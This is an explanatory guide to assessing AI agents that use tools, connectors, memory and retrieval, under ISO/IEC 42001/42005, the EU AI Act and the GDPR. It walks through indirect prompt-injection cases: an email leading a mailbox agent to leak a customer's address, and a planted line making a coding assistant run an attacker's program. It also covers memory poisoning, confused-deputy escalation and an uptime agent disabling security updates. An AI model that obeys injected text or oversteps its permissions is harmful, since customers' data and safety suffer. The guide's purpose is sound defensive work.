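# Risk and impact assessment for AI agents that use tools, connectors, memory and retrieved documents

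## What risk assessment, impact assessment and threat modelling each ask

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It may search files, send messages, change records or run code, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. An organisation that wants to deploy an agent needs an AI risk assessment to judge what could go wrong for the organisation, and an AI impact assessment to judge what the agent could do to other people. Threat modelling, a practice from software security, identifies specific failures to examine in both assessments.

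Suppose an online heater shop gives an agent access to its customer mailbox. The agent reads each email, looks up the order, and writes and sends an answer. In a risk assessment, the shop asks how this could affect its own aims. For example, the agent could promise refunds the shop does not owe or leak customer records. The shop asks how likely such outcomes are and whether the risk is more than it will accept. In an impact assessment, the shop asks whom the answers can affect and how, including when nothing malfunctions. A customer might follow wrong advice about a faulty heater, people who write in a second language might get worse answers than everyone else, and the staff who used to answer the mail may lose that work. In threat modelling, the shop asks how a bad outcome could come about. For example, a stranger could send an email containing instructions for the agent, which it might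 follow and send the stranger someone else's address.

### The two assessments in ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), is an international standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation directs its use of AI. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and the effect can be good or bad.

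Clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to set up a risk assessment process that identifies risks which "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", then analyses and evaluates them. Analysis means estimating the consequences, estimating the realistic likelihood where that applies, and determining the level of risk. Evaluation means comparing that level with criteria for acceptable risk, which the organisation must also establish, and ranking the risks for treatment. Repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", so two teams that assess the mailbox agent at different times cannot each invent their own scale.

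Clause 6.1.4 covers the impact assessment, which the standard defines as a formal, documented process in which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses impacts on individuals, groups and societies. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical national edition, gives the clause in full. The assessment must cover deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of the technical and social setting and the law that applies there.

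Risk assessment and impact assessment are less distinct than their names suggest. *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, from the British trade association techUK, says that impact assessments identify foreseeable impacts and risk assessments set out strategies for mitigating them. That division does not fit ISO/IEC 42001 very well, because mitigation has its own clause there, 6.1.3, and the definition of an impact assessment already includes addressing the impacts. An organisation also cannot divide the work by who is affected, since clause 6.1.2 counts consequences to individuals and societies as well as to the organisation.

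Risk and impact assessments are easier to tell apart by where they start. A risk assessment starts from the organisation's objectives, so it covers effects on customers that bear on those objectives. An impact assessment starts from the people affected. The shop may have no objective that suffers when second-language customers get vaguer answers, so a risk assessment alone could miss the problem.

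Clause 6 tells the organisation to design each process and clause 8 tells it to run them.

| Process | Design | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6.1.2: identify, analyse and evaluate risks | 8.2: repeat at planned intervals, and when significant changes are proposed or occur |
| Risk treatment | 6.1.3: choose controls, justify any left out, get management approval for the plan and for the risk that remains | 8.3: carry out the plan and verify that it works |
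| Impact assessment | 6.1.4: determine consequences for individuals, groups and societies | 8.4: repeat at planned intervals, and when significant changes are proposed |

All six clauses use the word "shall", which marks a requirement, and an organisation can seek certification against them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists risk assessment, impact assessment and risk treatment as the three requirements of clauses 6.1.2 to 6.1.4. The certificate covers the management system, so it is evidence that the shop has a working process for assessing agents, but it does not certify the mailbox agent as safe.

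ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), was published in May and "provides guidance" rather than setting requirements. It covers how and when to carry out an impact assessment and how to document one, including the harms it finds and the changes that call for a reassessment. An organisation can use it to build the process required by clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001. However, ISO/IEC 42001 describes a process for identifying, evaluating and addressing impacts, while the final draft of 42005, dated January 2025, describes one by which an organisation "considers" them. An organisation that wants certification should follow the stricter wording in 42001.

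Clause 6.1.4 requires the organisation to consider the results of the impact assessment in the risk assessment, and a note to clause 6.1.2 suggests using them to estimate consequences. If the shop's impact assessment finds that wrong advice about a heater could injure someone, that injury goes into the risk assessment as a consequence separate from the shop's liability for it. If the shop records the harm only as a legal cost, it can look small when the injured person is unlikely to sue.

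The link in the other direction is looser. The guidance on documenting impact assessments in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition suggests recording predictable failures and their potential impacts, which requires identifying those failures first.

### What threat modelling adds

Clause 6.1.2 requires an organisation to identify risks but does not specify a method. This is a gap because people tend to list topics first, such as "data leak" or "prompt injection", whose realistic likelihood nobody can estimate.

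Threat modelling is a structured search for the ways in which someone could attack a system or in which it could fail unaided. The people who do it work from a description of the system's parts and the data that flows between them. They end up with sequences of events, each with a starting point, a series of steps, the conditions under which each step succeeds, and a harm at the end. For the leaked address in the shop's mailbox, the sequence might run like this:

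1. An outsider sends the shop an email that contains instructions for the agent. Anyone with an email account can do this.
2. The agent reads the email and follows the outsider's instructions. Whether it does depends on the model and on any filters in front of it.
3. The agent looks up another customer's order. It can do so only if its access extends beyond the orders of the person who wrote in.
4. The agent puts that customer's address in its reply and sends it. It can do so only if no person or program checks outgoing mail.

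The shop can quickly settle the third step by checking the agent's permissions, but the second needs testing. With both answers, the risk assessor has a basis for estimating likelihood, and the impact assessor can consider the particular person affected at the end of the chain. A leaked address is a nuisance for most customers, but it could be a catastrophe for someone hiding from a former partner.

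*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, draws such sequences as a graph. The nodes are stages in the agent's work or states of the system, and each arrow is labelled with the attacker's technique and the conditions it needs to succeed. One path starts at a web page the attacker controls, passes through text the agent retrieves and a harmful command the model writes, and ends at an altered system file. Each defence is marked on the arrows it would block, which makes it easy to see when a proposed control blocks none.

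A sequence of events can lead to harm without an attacker. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent might disable security updates to avoid reboots. A threat model that lists only hostile outsiders would leave this out.

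Threat modelling also misses some harms, because it covers only attacks and failures. The staff who answered mail, for example, lose that work because the agent works as intended. Only an impact assessment covers effects of this kind, so even a careful threat model cannot replace one.

### The parts of an agent and the loop it runs

The description that a threat model starts from has to name the agent's parts. Six are enough for most purposes:

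- The model is the language model itself, which takes in text and produces text.
- The instructions set out the agent's task and limits. The shop writes them in advance, and software places them before the model each time it runs.
- A tool is a function the agent can call, such as sending an email, running code or querying a database.
- A connector is an authorised link that lets the agent reach the data or functions of another system. The shop's agent has one to the mailbox and another to the order system.
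- Persistent memory is information the agent stores in one session and can use in later ones, for example a note that a customer prefers short replies.
- A retrieval source is a collection of documents or web pages that software searches for text to put before the model. Here it would be the heater manuals and the returns policy.

The Australian Signals Directorate has a similar list (model, tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows) but no separate entry for connectors. A separate entry is useful because a connector determines whose data the agent can reach when it uses a tool, while the tool itself determines only the kind of action. A "read order" tool is harmless or dangerous depending on whether its connection gives access to one customer's orders or everybody's.

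These parts work in a loop, which Dehghantanha describes as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the system's state. Suppose a customer emails a shop to ask where a parcel is. Software combines the shop's instructions, the email and any stored notes into one text and passes it to the model. The model plans by producing a request for an order lookup. The software runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This time the model writes a reply and a request to send it. The software sends the reply and may store a note for next time. The loop ends when the agent has met the goal, run out of budget or refused to go on.

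The model only writes requests, and ordinary software carries them out in the mailbox. The shop can therefore check each request before it runs, and Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs this validation.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model, as a user of a public chatbot might. In indirect injection, the text is in content the agent reads, so the attacker doesn't need to use the system. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant that a user asks to set up a popular software project. Somebody has planted a line addressed to AI systems in the project's description file. The assistant reads the file as part of the job and runs the attacker's program, even though the user did nothing wrong and may never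 have seen the line.

The shop's agent faces mostly indirect prompt injection, because its only job is to read emails from people it does not work for. An attacker needs only the shop's email address to send it malicious instructions.

The model can fail to ignore such text because the software joins the shop's instructions, the email, the retrieved pages and the earlier tool results into one input sequence, and the model computes its next words from all of it. Developers mark the source of each passage and train models to give the operator's instructions precedence, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in the mechanism enforces. Programmers can avoid a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command, but an ordinary language model has no equivalent second channel.

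A rule such as "never follow instructions in an email" would stop the agent from working, because customer requests such as "cancel my order" or "send it to my office" are instructions. The agent has to act on some requests and disregard others, depending on who is allowed to ask for what, and the wording of an email is poor evidence of that.

Dehghantanha finds that cleaning the input, separating roles and marking off outside text all help but are not yet reliable, and concludes that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The evidence dates from 2023 to 2025, and models have changed a great deal since, so it is not a reliable source of success rates for today's agents. The conclusion is best read as a rule for designing systems so that a successful injection does limited damage, not as an estimate of likelihood. An assessor who records every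 injection as certain will end up rating every risk in the register as urgent.

### What changes when a system acts

The Australian Signals Directorate distinguishes generative AI, which makes content for people to use or act on, from agentic AI, which can plan and take actions without human intervention. With a chatbot, a person usually reads the answer before anything follows from it. People assessing older systems could often rely on this informal safeguard without recording it. Once the shop lets its agent send replies unreviewed, no one can catch a strange draft caused by an injection before the agent emails it.

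The agent also acts with the shop's authority. A customer cannot open the order database, but the agent can, so a customer who persuades the agent to look something up is in effect using the agent's access. Security engineers call a trusted program a confused deputy when someone induces it to use its authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

Mistakes also spread further, because each step's output is the next step's input. An agent can save a false statement from an email to memory, and that note can affect a reply to the same customer weeks later. Assessors therefore have to follow outside text through every step it can influence, a method called taint tracing.

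The directorate's customer-support example combines several of these changes. An organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up accounts, and adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing the component's privileges. The system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on the old permissions and can call account functions that should have needed a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is invented and doesn't indicate how often such attacks happen. It does show that little of the danger lies in the text the agent writes, so an assessment that tested only the quality of its answers would have passed the agent.

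The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A mailbox containing customers' names, addresses and complaints is hard to call non-sensitive, so a shop that took the advice literally would have to limit what the agent can reach or keep it out of the mailbox.

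## When an assessment is due and when it must be redone

An organisation should assess an AI agent before its first use, and again before any change that could alter its risks or its effects on people. The law requires this for some agents. For the rest, the organisation needs its own written rule on which agents get a full assessment and which changes require the assessment to be redone.

### Legal duties as of December 2026

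| Duty | Who must carry it out | Trigger | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | First use of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data | Processing likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms | 25 May 2018 |
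| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making) | Federal departments | Launch of a system that makes or supports administrative decisions | 1 April 2020 |
| AI impact assessment (US budget office memorandum M-25-21) | Federal agencies | AI output as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | April 2026 |
| Risk assessment (California privacy regulations) | Businesses under the state's consumer privacy act | Processing with significant privacy risk, including automated technology for significant decisions | 1 January 2026 for new processing; end of 2027 for existing processing |

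The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Its Article 27, available in full on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, applies to organisations that use a system (deployers), not to the companies that build it. Annex III lists high-risk purposes such as selecting job applicants, marking exams and deciding on welfare benefits. The Commission's *Recital 96* page links private providers of public services to areas such as education, healthcare, social services and housing. An ordinary company that screens applicants with an agent is therefore using a high-risk system, but it has no duty under Article 27 because it doesn't provide a public service.

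The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed it by sixteen months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation also lets a deployer that has already done a data protection impact assessment copy or cross-refer to the relevant parts. The deployer will still have more to write because, as the law firm Freshfields explains, a fundamental rights assessment also covers matters such as freedom of expression and access to justice.

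The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 only after a significant change in their design. The same exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. It is unclear whether adding a connector or letting the agent act without review would count as a significant design change, so a deployer relying on the exemption should keep dated records of both.

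If the heater shop is in the EU, the relevant duty today is Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. European data protection authorities have published nine signs of high-risk processing, including large scale, vulnerable people and innovative technology, and say that two are usually enough to require an assessment. An agent that reads every customer's email could easily show two. The EU is also revising the GDPR, but separately and more slowly. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. A month later, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) still described the changes as proposals, so the shop should work from the current Article 35.

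The Colorado AI Act, the best-known US state law requiring AI impact assessments, never took effect. Legislators delayed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law dates from 14 May and takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the annual impact assessments but keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A compliance plan that still cites Colorado as a reason for yearly assessments is therefore out of date.

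### Deciding which agents need a full assessment

Few organisations can assess every agent in depth, so most need triage, a quick check to decide how much assessment each agent gets. Clause 5.4.4 of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 allows this. An organisation that assesses only "high-risk" systems should write down what it means by the term and what triggers an assessment. It can use a shortened impact assessment for triage.

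Laws define "high-risk" differently. The AI Act's definition depends mostly on whether a system's purpose is on a list, while the GDPR's depends on the likely danger to the people whose data is processed. The draft standard uses the broader term "sensitive use", meaning a use that can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies. An organisation's own definition should cover every legal category that applies to it, and will usually need to be broader.

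Suppose a company buys a general-purpose office agent that can search staff mailboxes, read shared files and draft documents. On the screening form, the buyer truthfully answers that the system is not for hiring, lending or medical decisions. Three months later, a manager tells the agent to read forty job applications and suggest five people to interview. Hiring is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but nobody fills in a second form because the company didn't buy the agent as a hiring tool.

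The company may also have taken on new legal duties. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider normally has to help by supplying technical documentation, but the European Union's new regulation confirms that a provider is exempt if it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. Such an exclusion in the supplier's terms could leave the company responsible for a system it cannot document.

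The Act also exempts some listed uses that pose little risk, such as narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. A supplier might describe sorting applications as preparation for a human decision, but the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, wants authorities to apply the exemption clearly and narrowly so that it does not become a loophole. An internal screening form can also become a loophole, especially when the person filling it in wants the agent approved.

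For agents, questions about access and actions work better than questions about purpose:

- Whose data can the agent read?
- Can people outside the organisation put text in front of it, for example by sending an email?
- What can it send, change, buy or delete without a person's approval?
- Does it keep information between sessions?
- Could a user direct it to a task that affects someone's job, money, health, home or legal position, and what would prevent that?

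A workable rule is to require a full assessment if users could give the agent such a consequential task and only their own judgment would stop them, or if the agent reads outsiders' text and can also act without approval. An agent that meets neither condition gets a short assessment if it reads personal or confidential data, and otherwise just an entry in the inventory. The shop's mailbox agent needs a full assessment because it reads strangers' emails and sends replies without review. The office assistant needs one because people could use it on job applications, unless the company can block that use.

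"Don't know" should count as the riskier answer to a triage question. Kumar's *The FRIA is coming*, an October 2026 article drawing on conversations with privacy and security teams, reports that these teams can usually describe the model, the supplier and the intended use. They are much less certain about what the agent can reach once someone connects it to company systems. This is one practitioner's impression, not a survey, but triage depends on knowing what the agent can reach.

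### Choosing the unit of assessment

An assessment also needs a defined scope. Under Clause 5.5 of the ISO/IEC draft, the scope can be a whole system or one component, and an organisation with interconnected AI systems should consider whether to assess them together. For agents, there are four realistic units to assess.

Assessing the model takes the least work, because a company with 300 agents built on two models would need only two assessments and could reuse the supplier's test results. But a model assessment does not cover which customers' orders an agent can look up or whether anyone checks its emails, so it is useful only as an input to a more specific assessment.

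The product, such as an office assistant bought from one supplier, is the natural unit for purchasing and legal review because it comes with a contract, documentation and a stated purpose. But two departments can connect the same product to very different data. Kumar argues that a connector's permissions often matter more than the model's architecture, since even an ordinary model with broad access can create serious problems. A product assessment is therefore reliable only for settings that every department shares.

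A workflow assessment follows a task from the first input to the final effect, including transfers between agents. This suits both threat modelling and impact assessment, because attacks and harms often cross from one system to another. The effort required depends on how many kinds of work there are, which usually grows more slowly than the number of agents. However, an agent that serves several workflows has to be assessed in each, and somebody has to notice when a team starts using it for a new one.

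The most exact unit to assess is the configured agent, meaning one particular combination of model, instructions, tools, connectors, memory and documents. Each assessment then describes a system that actually runs. But the work is hard to sustain across many agents. If a full assessment takes 20 hours, 300 agents need 6,000 hours, or more than three years of one person's work, and many of the reports will be near copies that nobody reads closely.

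A combination is more practical. The organisation assesses each workflow in full and sets limits on what any agent in it may access and do. It then briefly checks each configured agent against those limits. With 12 workflows at 20 hours each and 300 checks at one hour each, the total falls to 540 hours. These figures are illustrative, but the time saved will be large wherever many agents do similar work.

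For customer mail, the ceiling might let an agent read the sender's order records and send replies, but not issue refunds. Twenty regional versions within that ceiling could share one assessment, but a version that issues refunds would need its own. Article 27 of the AI Act permits something like this, letting a deployer rely on an earlier assessment "in similar cases".

A mistake in a shared assessment affects every agent it covers. If the assessor wrongly believed that the order system limits access to one customer, all twenty agents carry the same unnoticed risk. The permission settings should therefore enforce the written ceiling, and someone should check the settings of a few agents in each group.

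### Changes that reopen an assessment

Clause 5.4.2 of the ISO/IEC draft lists changes after which an organisation should consider reassessment. They include changes in the intended use or users, in customer expectations, in the system's data, type, complexity or performance, and in its operating environment. The clause does not mention connectors or memory, so an organisation has to work out how it applies to agents.

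| Change to the agent | Closest trigger in clause 5.4.2 | What to reassess first |
|---|---|---|
| New connector | Data used; operating environment | Whose data the agent can now reach, and whether outsiders can write to the connected system |
| Wider permission | Complexity or type of system | The worst action the agent could take if it followed an attacker's instructions |
| Memory switched on | Data used; type of system | What the agent stores about whom, and how a false note could affect later work |
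| New document source | Data used | Who can edit the documents, and who is allowed to see them |
| Model update | Performance | Whether the results of earlier tests still hold, including tests of prompt injection |
| Higher autonomy | Intended use; operating environment | Which errors a human reviewer used to catch |

An increase in autonomy is the easiest of these to miss, because it can happen without any change to the software. If the shop's staff review every draft in January but only one in ten by June, most of the agent's mistakes now reach customers.

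The clause also covers changes in the agent's surroundings, such as new laws, contracts, internal policies, affected groups, locations or business sectors. If the shop starts selling in another country, its agent may be identical, but it now answers people in a language nobody tested, under different consumer law. A technical change log would not show this, so the people who handle expansion and contracts need to know that their work can trigger a reassessment too.

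The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 places both assessments "prior to implementing the change triggering reassessment". CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary of the published edition, gives similar triggers but does not mention that the assessments come first. An organisation can instead base the rule on ISO/IEC 42001, which requires it to repeat both assessments when someone proposes a significant change. Assessing first matters in practice because some effects outlast the change. If the shop connects its agent to a complaints archive for a week, the agent may copy details from it into memory, and disconnecting the archive will not delete them.

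Most changes do not need a fresh assessment. An assessor can mark the existing threat sequences and affected groups that the change touches, and reconsider only those. If the shop adds a new heater manual to a collection that only its own staff can edit, this might take ten minutes. The assessor would need to redo much of the threat model if the shop added a public customer forum, because anyone could then put text in front of the agent.

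Each new version should always be compared with the last version that had a full assessment, because comparing it only with the previous version would miss the combined effect of several small changes. A team might add read access to orders, then to invoices, then memory, then automatic sending, and judge each step minor compared with the one before. Together, these steps turn a drafting aid into an agent that can send out stored financial details.

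Sometimes a supplier makes the change with little notice. If the shop can keep the old model for a few weeks, it should test the new one before switching. If not, it can require human approval for outgoing emails until it has tested the new one. The shop can only assess changes it knows about, so contracts should require suppliers to give notice of new models and new tool functions.

### Records that make assessments comparable

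Suppose the shop rates the likelihood of a leaked address at four out of five in March and two out of five in September. The score may have dropped because the agent now has access to fewer orders, because the scale changed, or because a more optimistic person did the scoring. Without records of these changes, the shop cannot tell whether the risk has fallen.

Deciding when an agent must be assessed or reassessed depends on a versioned inventory, a list of agents that keeps each past configuration when a new one replaces it. Each version's entry should list the model, the instructions, the tools, the connectors with their permissions, the memory settings, the document sources and the actions that need approval. It should also name the agent's owner and link to the assessment that covers that version. An entry such as "customer service assistant, approved" is useless because nobody can later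 work out what was approved.

The scoring criteria need version numbers too, and they should stay fixed between reviews. If the organisation has to revise them, it should score the old configuration again on the new scale before comparing it with the new configuration, so that reviewers don't mistake a change in wording for an improvement in safety.

Each assessment should name its assessor, so that a later assessor can ask why they made a particular judgement. The ISO/IEC draft advises organisations to consider experience, competence and access to information when they assign the work. For agents, access matters most, because an assessor who cannot see the live permission settings has to rely on what the project team believes they are.

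Every change of score needs a reason and evidence. "Likelihood reduced from four to two because the order lookup now accepts only the sender's own order number; tested on 3 September" is enough, because a reviewer can repeat the test. "Likelihood reduced following review" gives the reviewer nothing to check. An unchanged score also needs a short note if the agent has changed, since the assessor may have just copied the old number.

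CMS recommends keeping impact assessments in one central repository, which makes it easier to find every agent affected by the same problem. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends central oversight points, or "control towers", and monitoring of tool use, memory, authorisations and changes in the operating environment. Automated monitoring of this kind can show when a live agent no longer matches its inventory entry. A small organisation could get much of the benefit by exporting the agent's settings every month and comparing them with the previous export.

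### Reviews at fixed intervals and reviews after changes

A review at a fixed interval is easy to plan and audit, but it is slow to catch changes. If changes happen at random through the year, an annual review reaches each one after six months on average. An agent given access to the wrong mailbox in February could expose that mailbox until the next review in January.

Reviews triggered by change avoid that delay, provided somebody notices the change and reports it. Several important changes have no obvious date. An agent's memory grows one note at a time, and colleagues edit documents in a source the organisation approved long ago. An agent that works with an employee's permissions gains access when that employee changes jobs, even though nobody has modified the agent. Staff may also gradually stop reading the agent's drafts.

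Organisations need both scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by change, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires. California's regulations also require a business to review its risk assessment at least every three years and to update it within 45 days of a material change. Article 27 of the AI Act sets no fixed interval. The deployer must update its assessment when it considers that one of the required elements has changed, so a deployer that doesn't check for changes may never update it.

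There is little evidence on how long the interval should be. CMS suggests regular reviews linked to business or regulatory milestones but doesn't name a period. Three months seems reasonable for an agent that reads outsiders' text and acts without approval, and a year for one that only searches internal documents. An organization can then adjust the schedule based on the results. If a scheduled review of the mailbox agent reveals a connector that nobody reported, the shop should find out why the change trigger failed and review the agent more often until the trigger works.

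## Mapping an agent's workflow and finding threats on the map

An assessor finds threats by mapping the agent's workflow, meaning the steps it takes on a task and the data that moves between them, and then following outside data through the map. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, repeats four questions that any threat model should answer: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. Mapping the workflow answers the first question and makes the second much easier, because people can point at a place on the map and ask who could put text there.

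### Listing the parts and who controls them

The list starts with the model, instructions, tools, connectors, memory and retrieval sources. For each part the assessor records who configures it and, separately, whose words can end up in it. The two are often different people. For the heater shop's mailbox agent, part of the list might look like this:

| Part | Who configures it | Whose words can end up in it |
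|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The shop | Staff with access to the settings |
| Mailbox | The shop | Anyone with an email account |
| Order system | The shop | Staff, and customers who type delivery notes |
| Heater manuals | The shop | The manufacturers who wrote them |
| Memory | The shop | The agent, which may copy from emails |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | The tool's supplier |

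Customers can type anything into the delivery note, and the agent reads the note along with the rest of the order. Most teams would miss this risk and call the order system trusted because only staff can log in to it. Tool descriptions are also easy to forget. The model reads these short explanations of each tool when it decides which one to call, so whoever writes them can influence that decision.

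### Drawing the data flows and trust boundaries

Next, the assessor draws an arrow for every movement of data and labels it with what it carries and whose permissions it uses. A useful label would be "order details, read with the shop's own account" rather than "API". Returned data needs its own arrow. For example, an order lookup sends out a number and brings back text that goes straight to the model. Memory needs an arrow from the current session to later ones.

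A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that the organisation trusts to different degrees. In ordinary software, many of these boundaries lie at the edge of the company's network, but an agent also has several inside it. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026), a security architect's account of reviewing such systems, divides an agent into five zones: inputs, planning, tool execution, memory, and communication with other agents. *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider's conference talk on the same method, treats every hand-off between zones as a trust boundary. The talk also has a good rule for systems with several agents, which is to trust a message from another agent only as much as the least trustworthy input that agent has read. If one agent sorts the shop's emails and passes summaries to a second agent that pays refunds, the second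 agent should trust the summaries no more than the emails.

At each boundary, the assessor notes what checks the data and whether code enforces the check or the model has only been instructed to follow it. For example, the agent's instructions might include "Look up only the sender's order," but the model can still request other orders unless the order system rejects them. Drawing enforced checks as solid lines and instructions as dotted lines shows at a glance how much of the design depends on the model following its instructions.

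### Setting the autonomy level

In its June 2026 addendum on securing agentic AI, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore adopts four levels of autonomy from the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* defines the levels by how much the model determines the order of events.

| Level | How the system runs | Version of the shop's system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request leads to one call to one model | A clerk pastes in an email and gets a draft |
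| 1 | Several calls run in an order fixed in advance | Software has every email translated, then summarised |
| 2 | The model picks a branch at fixed decision points, and no branch loops back | The model labels an email "delivery", "fault" or "refund", and each label starts a fixed routine |
| 3 | The model freely decides which tools to call, revises its plan and decides when to stop | The mailbox agent as the shop now runs it |

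The boundary between levels 2 and 3 matters most for threat modelling. A level 2 workflow always moves forward, so it has a limited number of paths. With three decision points and three options at each, it has at most 27 paths (3 × 3 × 3). An assessor can list them all and look for the ones that carry an outsider's text to a risky action.

At level 3, the result of each tool call returns to the model, which can then call any tool again. An agent with four tools can make 4ⁿ different sequences of *n* calls. For ten calls, that is 1,048,576 sequences, even ignoring differences in what each call contains. A cap on the number of steps makes the number of sequences finite, but there are still far too many to check individually. An assessor therefore has to reason about what the agent could reach.

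A higher level makes an agent harder to predict, but not necessarily more dangerous. NVIDIA attributes most of the risk to the tools. A level 3 agent that can only search public manuals might mislead someone, but it can't spend money or send out a customer's file. A level 1 process that pays invoices could do serious damage if untrusted text reached the payment step. The map should therefore show the agent's level alongside a list of its sensitive actions, which NVIDIA defines as those that need the user's delegated authority or change something physical.

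The level is also partly a design choice. The shop could handle most of its mail with the level 2 version and pass anything unusual to a person. It would lose some flexibility, but it would be able to list the paths the system can take. Suppliers' labels don't reliably show the level, since a product sold as a "workflow" may contain a branch in which the model loops freely, and from that point on it is a level 3 system.

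### Tracing untrusted data

After drawing the flows, the assessor can begin taint tracing. NVIDIA's strict rule is that once untrusted data enters, every later model output, tool action and tool result is also untrusted. The system then either blocks sensitive tools for the rest of that run or asks a person to authorise them again.

At levels 1 and 2, an assessor can do the tracing on paper. The assessor starts at each source that outsiders can write to, colours the arrows leading away from it, and circles any sensitive action the colour reaches. In a level 1 workflow, the assessor can often fix the problem by reordering the steps so that the sensitive action runs before the untrusted text arrives.

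At level 3, almost everything on the map is soon marked as tainted. The shop's agent reads a stranger's email in its first step, so every later tool call is tainted. Any note it then saves is tainted too, as is each later session that reads the note. NVIDIA calls taint tracing at this level "almost intractable" in the general case. If tainted runs needed approval, a clerk would also have to review every outgoing email, which is the work the shop wanted the agent to take over. NVIDIA accepts manual approval of all potentially sensitive tools as a last resort, where neither taint tracing nor cleaning the incoming data is possible.

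The exercise is still worth doing when the whole map is coloured, because the team then knows that hostile text could reach the "send" function and can move on to what the agent could send. The team can also regain some precision by marking individual values instead of whole runs. If ordinary code takes the order number from the customer's logged-in account and the model cannot change it, that number stays clean even when the message is hostile. The free text of a reply can't be kept clean this way. Permissions should therefore depend on the few values that code controls, and the assessor should treat the rest as if an attacker had written it.

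### Writing each threat so that someone can check it

Each coloured route to a sensitive action is a candidate threat. The assessor writes it as a source, a path, an action and a consequence. Here are two for the shop, the first with an attacker and the second without:

| Source | Path | Action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger who emails the shop | Email, model, memory shared between customers, later session | The agent gives a customer a false address for returns | The customer loses the heater, and the shop owes a refund |
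| An old manual that nobody removed | Retrieval source, model, reply | The agent explains how to restart a recalled heater | Fire or injury in the customer's home |

This is slower than writing "memory poisoning" and "outdated data", but shorter descriptions can be useless. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared two industrial teams that analysed ordinary software with variants of the same method. The faster team documented 27 threats and the slower team 13. Assessors judged that 15 of the faster team's threats had too little information, which left it with 12 correct threats against the slower team's 13. For example, the faster team agreed that an attacker could hack a phone but did not discuss how. Two teams are a very small sample, but overly short entries are a familiar problem in risk registers.

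Schneider suggests another format, in which the analyst writes a sentence stating who the attacker is, what they want and why. This works well in a workshop and makes it easy to notice worries with no attacker behind them. It is less suited to accidents, such as the old manual causing a fire, because nobody intends them.

### What the established methods find and miss

Teams usually combine the map with a published method for finding threats. The best known is Microsoft's STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes two ways to use it. An analyst can examine each part of the diagram in turn, or each interaction between parts. Under "spoofing", for example, an analyst examining the shop's mailbox would ask whether someone could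 pose as a customer.

Newer methods have different starting points. OWASP has a list of 15 agentic threats and a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the surrounding ecosystem of agents. ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has a framework that starts with the agent's capabilities.

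System-theoretic analysis comes from accident prevention. The analyst treats the agent as a controller and asks whether each of its actions would be unsafe if the agent took it, failed to take it, took it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. For the shop, the analyst could find that the agent must pass a report of a gas smell to a person at once. Failing to do so would be unsafe even though it involves no attacker and no forbidden action.

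| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Forged identities, altered data, leaks, excess privileges | Harm from a series of permitted steps; text that changes the agent's goal |
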